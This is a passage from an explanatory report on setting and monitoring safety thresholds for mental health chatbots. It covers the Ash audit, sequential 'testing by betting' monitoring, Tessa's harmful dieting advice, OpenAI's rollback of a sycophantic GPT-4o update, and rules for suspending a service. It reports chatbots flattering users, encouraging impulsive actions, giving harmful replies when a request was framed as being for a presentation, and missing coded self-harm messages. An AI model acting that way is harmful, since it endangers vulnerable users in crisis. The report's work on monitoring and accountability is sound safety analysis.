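Setting the same minimum for every group could leave some people worse off. Suppose the invented service's severe failure rate is 0.8% in English and 4% in a language with few speakers and hardly any crisis lines. A 1% limit for every group would force the developer to withdraw the service either from everyone, which helps nobody, or from the second group, whose members may have nowhere else to go. A developer might also avoid small languages because 299 realistic test conversations, with clinicians to check them, cost about as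 much for a language with 10,000 speakers as for one with 100 million.

A minimum doesn't require equal performance. The developer doesn't have to make the English version worse, and can serve one group less well than another as long as both are above the minimum. If the version in the second language fails the minimum, the developer doesn't have to withdraw it completely. The developer could keep ordinary conversations available in that language but respond to any sign of crisis with a short reply that clinicians have checked and a direct connection to a person, if one is available.

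The decision is harder when a group has no such person. A chatbot that fails 4% of the time may then be much better than nothing, and the developer could reasonably allow a temporary exception for severe failures if it tells users about the higher rate and sets a date for meeting the minimum. The developer should make no exception for critical failures, because a chatbot that gives someone a method of suicide can leave them worse off than having no chatbot.

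People with few alternatives also have less protection when the chatbot fails. An adult who gets a poor answer may call a doctor or wake a partner, while an isolated 14-year-old may do neither. If a missed crisis is twice as likely to lead to a death in one group as in another, an equal limit on failures exposes that group to twice the risk. To protect both groups equally, the developer would have to set the higher-risk group's limit at half the other's.

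## Checking the threshold after release and deciding when to withdraw

A chatbot can meet its limits for every group at release and exceed them a month later. The developer may update the model, people may start using it differently, or the test conversations may never have resembled the real ones.

An update can greatly change a model's behaviour. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, sent 30 risky prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to three successive OpenAI models, 100 times each. An AI grader marked 20% of GPT-5's replies as harmful, 52% of GPT-5.1's and 43% of GPT-5.2's. The researchers used the API, without ChatGPT's safeguards, and 30 prompts are too few to rank the models. But a company that tested its app on GPT-5 and then switched to GPT-5.1 would have good reason to test it again.

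Users also change after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. If more of the invented service's users only hinted at danger, its failure rate would rise even if the model stayed the same.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends monitoring a system until its operator retires it, and recalibrating the monitoring thresholds after major changes. Recalibrating those thresholds is sensible, but the minimum reliability threshold should stay fixed. Otherwise, a developer could respond to every rise in failures by lowering it.

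### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

The largest published check of a mental health chatbot in real use is the January 2026 audit of Ash, Slingshot's therapy chatbot. Stamatis and colleagues first ran Ash through four existing tests without the separate classifier that watches for suicide and self-harm risk in the live app. On the 30 risky prompts, 6.2% of Ash's replies were harmful. On the ten about suicide and self-harm, the rate was 0.4%, but rose to 10% when the researchers added that the request was for a presentation. Ash gave almost no unsafe replies in two other tests.

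In the fourth test, Ash directly answered 11.3% of questions about suicide. It did so most often when someone with suicidal thoughts wanted advice, which is when a chatbot should answer. The 11.3% therefore isn't really a failure rate, though the researchers report it alongside the harmful replies.

For the audit, the researchers took 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data. An AI judge read each one four times, and clinical psychologists reviewed the 344 conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier hadn't. The 0.38% miss rate mentioned earlier comes from three of these, in which the psychologists found a risk but Ash had offered no crisis resources.

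All three misses involved self-harm, so the review found no suicide risk that went without crisis resources. In one conversation, the user wrote only the letters "SH", in the last message. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash helped the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources, and the user later left grateful feedback.

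The audit's three misses in 20,000 conversations, or 0.015%, can't be compared directly with the much higher failure rates in the tests. Most of those conversations involved no crisis, whereas nearly every test prompt was about a dangerous subject. The live app also had its classifier, and the audit counted missing crisis resources rather than harmful content.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, which benefits from a low figure. They acknowledge that it is a lower bound, because clinicians read only some of the conversations. The review leaves several things unknown:

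- Nobody read the 19,200 conversations that the judge didn't flag. If clinicians had read a random 300 of them and found no misses, there could still have been about 190 in the rest.
- Clinicians didn't read the 456 flagged conversations that the classifier caught. The audit counted these as successes because a crisis banner appeared, whatever Ash wrote beneath it.
- The judge needed to flag a September conversation only once in four readings, but a December one three times. Clinicians therefore saw 276 conversations from the first batch and 68 from the second, so the lack of misses in December is weaker evidence.
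- A transcript can't reveal a danger that the user never hinted at, or what the user did afterwards.

The audit also shows that a disclaimer doesn't prevent conversations about crises. Slingshot said on its website that Ash "isn't built for crisis situations", according to a document hosted by the FDA, but about 2.7% of the audited conversations appear to have involved a risk of suicide or self-harm.

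### Estimating the misses nobody has seen

The invented service has the same problem on a larger scale. Its detector misses 75 crises a month among 988,590 unflagged conversations. The developer doesn't know this and has to estimate it. Suppose clinicians read a random 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no missed crisis, which would happen about 80% of the time. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the rate of misses could still be 0.1%:

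988,590 × 0.001 ≈ 990 missed crises

The detector catches 1,425 crises a month. If it also missed 990, it would be missing 41% of all crises instead of 5%, and the clean sample could not rule this out. To support a limit of 75 misses, clinicians would need a clean sample of about 39,500 conversations. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 6,600 hours.

**Sampling by detector score** uses those hours better. Suppose 60 of the 75 misses are among the 2% of unflagged conversations with the highest detector scores. A sample of 3,000 from this group would contain about nine misses, and the developer could estimate that the whole group contained between 27 and 113. The other 15 misses would be among the 969,000 conversations with lower scores, where finding no misses in a sample of 3,000 would still not rule out a total of about 970.

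This method therefore finds near misses but reveals little about crises that the detector confidently classified as safe. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The classifier didn't flag messages written only in this code, although the chatbot understood them. A second detector that works differently can find some of these cases, as the AI judge did for Ash. The review intrudes on users' privacy because staff read intimate conversations, nearly all from people who were not in crisis. Removing names and asking for consent reduce the intrusion.

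Contacting people after a conversation can reveal dangers that were never in the transcript, as it did for callers to American crisis lines. A chatbot company could message a sample of users, but it would need their contact details, and a relative might see the message. The people in most danger may also be the least likely to reply.

**User reports** intrude least on privacy because people choose what to send. But they don't show how many conversations took place in total, and someone in crisis may not recognise a bad answer. Relatives can report only what they know. Chatterjee reports that Sophie Rottenberg's mother knew her daughter was anxious and sleeping badly, but didn't know about the suicidal thoughts Sophie had confided to ChatGPT.

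**Linkage to health records** can show whether users later went into hospital or died. It is the most intrusive method, because someone has to connect users' private conversations to their medical histories, though an independent body could do the matching and give the developer only totals. The method is also slow, because few cases would appear each year. If 10% of the invented service's users consented, the records would cover about 90 of its 900 missed crises a year. If 5% of those led to hospital treatment, researchers would see four or five cases each year.

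### A running test

These methods produce a stream of graded conversations, and the developer has to decide when the failures amount to a breach of the threshold. Repeating an ordinary statistical test every week doesn't work, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test. If that chance is 5% in a single week, it reaches 93% over a year.

A sequential test lets the developer check the failure rate after every conversation. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses a form called testing by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the failure rate is above the limit, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly at the limit. If the service stays within the limit, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching £20, however long the betting lasts. Reaching £20 is therefore good evidence that the service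 has exceeded the limit.

The invented service limits severe failures to 1%. Suppose the gambler bets as if the true rate were 3%. The stake then changes after each conversation:

- after a failure, multiply it by 0.03 ÷ 0.01 = 3
- after an adequate response, multiply it by 0.97 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.98.

If five of the first 100 conversations fail, the stake is 3⁵ × 0.9798⁹⁵, or about £35, and the alarm sounds. With four failures, it is about £11, and monitoring continues.

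| Conversations reviewed | Failures expected at a 1% rate | Failures needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 |
| 500 | 5 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 21 |

If the true rate rose to 3%, the alarm would sound after roughly 260 conversations on average. That would take five or six days if reviewers graded every crisis the detector caught, and about eight people would receive a severely inadequate response in that time. A rise to only 2% would take more than five weeks to detect.

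A long record with few failures also delays the alarm. After 500 conversations with five failures, the stake would have fallen to a penny, and the test would need about 600 more conversations to detect a rise in the failure rate to 3%. The developer should therefore restart the test after every update and at regular intervals, although each restart adds up to a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The main cost of monitoring is human grading. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a method called prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines many AI-generated grades with a small number of human ones and still limits false alarms. *CENTRY* also notes that these monitors can detect a breach but not identify which part of the system caused it. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a service is safe, because the running test is based on the assumption that the service meets the limit until failures accumulate.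 It therefore can't replace the test before release, which is based on the opposite assumption.

### How Tessa changed after its tests

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, is an early example of a system that changed after researchers had tested it. Its original version relied mainly on prewritten replies. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team reviewed Tessa's conversations every month for six months, covering up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users in at most 60 hours of reading. The reviews found serious mistakes. For example, when a user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa told them to keep recognising their great qualities. The team rewrote such replies, and later reviews found only minor errors.

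In 2022, Cass, which operated Tessa, added a generative AI feature that wrote new answers. Cass said its contract with the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) covered the change. NEDA said that nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have approved it, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

An early warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass removed the wording, which it said came from a prewritten script. In early 2023, NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature to Cass, which said it had dealt with that as well. In May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa for help and received advice on cutting calories and losing weight.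 NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after she sent it screenshots of the conversation.

Both organisations treated the earlier complaints as isolated faults, though either complaint could have prompted them to repeat the researchers' review on the new version. They apparently didn't, so outsiders could not tell how many of Tessa's roughly 2,500 users had received harmful advice, as Gizmodo reported.

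NEDA was also closing its human helpline, which had run for more than 20 years. People who had relied on the helpline were losing it just as the chatbot became unavailable, though NEDA still offered a screening tool and a list of resources.

### What should trigger a suspension

A developer should write its suspension rules before release, when it has no bad results to explain away. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends responses that grow with the severity of the problem, from extra logging to isolating the system. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a failure budget with warnings at 50% and 80% of the limit. The invented service may have 15 severe failures a month, so its rules might be:

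| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| 8 severe failures in a month | Review more conversations |
| 12 severe failures in a month | Stop all updates and prepare the previous version |
| One confirmed critical failure | Block that kind of reply the same day and search for similar cases |
| An alarm from the running test, or repeated critical failures with the same cause | Restore the last version that passed, or stop the chatbot from handling crises |

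More than 15 failures in one month is not enough to justify a suspension, because a service with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would exceed 15 in 43% of months by chance.

How much evidence a developer needs before withdrawing a model also depends on what users will have instead. If the developer can restore a version that met the limits, a false alarm does little harm, so the developer should act early. It needs stronger evidence if withdrawal would leave users with nothing.

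### A rollback in 2025, and other withdrawals

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how quickly a company can act. The update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, which OpenAI recognised as a risk to mental health. The update had done well in formal tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

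OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night as a partial fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The invented service would have handled about 250 crisis conversations between the start of such a release and the end of the rollback. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when its measurements look good.

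A rollback helps only if the earlier version was good enough. Adam Raine died two weeks before this update, so his parents' allegations concern earlier versions of ChatGPT.

Other companies have restricted or closed their services:

- Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, announced in October 2025 that it would end chats for under-18s by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours a day and then reduced the limit, according to Fortune (2025). It was responding partly to scrutiny from regulators.
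- The founder of Yara AI closed its therapy app in November 2025 after deciding that it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems, Fortune (2025) reports.
- Slingshot withdrew Ash from the United Kingdom in January 2026 over concerns that it might break regulations, according to Aguilar (2026), in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*

The companies in these accounts acted on user feedback, legal pressure or a founder's judgement. No account describes a company acting because its measured failure rate had crossed a limit it had set in advance.

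### Who may suspend a service

A developer can act fastest, but it loses money and users by doing so. It should therefore name a person who can stop the chatbot from handling crises, and who doesn't need approval from anyone responsible for growth. An organisation that offers another company's chatbot needs the same power, and a contract that requires notice of every update. NEDA was able to remove Tessa, but said it hadn't known the chatbot had been updated.

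Outside testers can ask a company to act, but they cannot compel it to. For example, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* called on OpenAI to pause marketing the product.

Regulators have more power, but they act slowly. In the most serious cases, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to make internet providers block a service, but neither Ofcom nor the courts can close a website. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required four companion chatbot companies to explain how they protected children. It found that three of them did not direct users who mentioned self-harm to crisis support. One of the three, Chub AI, withdrew from Australia.

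*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that expire after a set time and that regulators can revoke, so a system that no longer complies automatically loses its permission to operate. An expiry date would force developers to repeat their tests. But an automatic shutdown could endanger people who use the service in a crisis, unless the certificate also required a replacement.

### What users are offered instead

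The invented service has about 50 crisis conversations a day, so some users will probably be in danger whenever it shuts down. They need a direct connection to a crisis line in their own language and country before they see any explanation or political appeal from the company. Fortune (2025) reported that after Illinois restricted AI therapy, people who downloaded Ash there saw a message urging them to email their legislators.

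Suddenly withdrawing a chatbot can itself raise the risk for people who rely on it. In one of the earlier break-even examples, users had a 3.1% risk of death without the chatbot, so withdrawing it would prevent deaths only if it failed more than 10% of the time. If losing it suddenly raised that risk to 3.2%, the break-even failure rate would double. So if a service's severe failure rate rises from 1% to 3%, the developer should usually keep it open for ordinary conversations while repairing it, and give anyone who shows signs of danger a short, clinician-checked reply and a connection to a person.

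A gradual closure gives people time to save their conversations and find other support, and it gives the developer time to warn helplines that may receive more calls. But a month's notice also means another month of failures. If a chatbot is giving people information about suicide methods, the developer should immediately stop it from handling crises, even if the rest of the service closes gradually.

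Before a suspended chatbot handles crises again, it should pass the original test on new conversations, including many of the kind it failed. The developer should also tell the affected users what went wrong, because some may still be acting on a dangerous answer.
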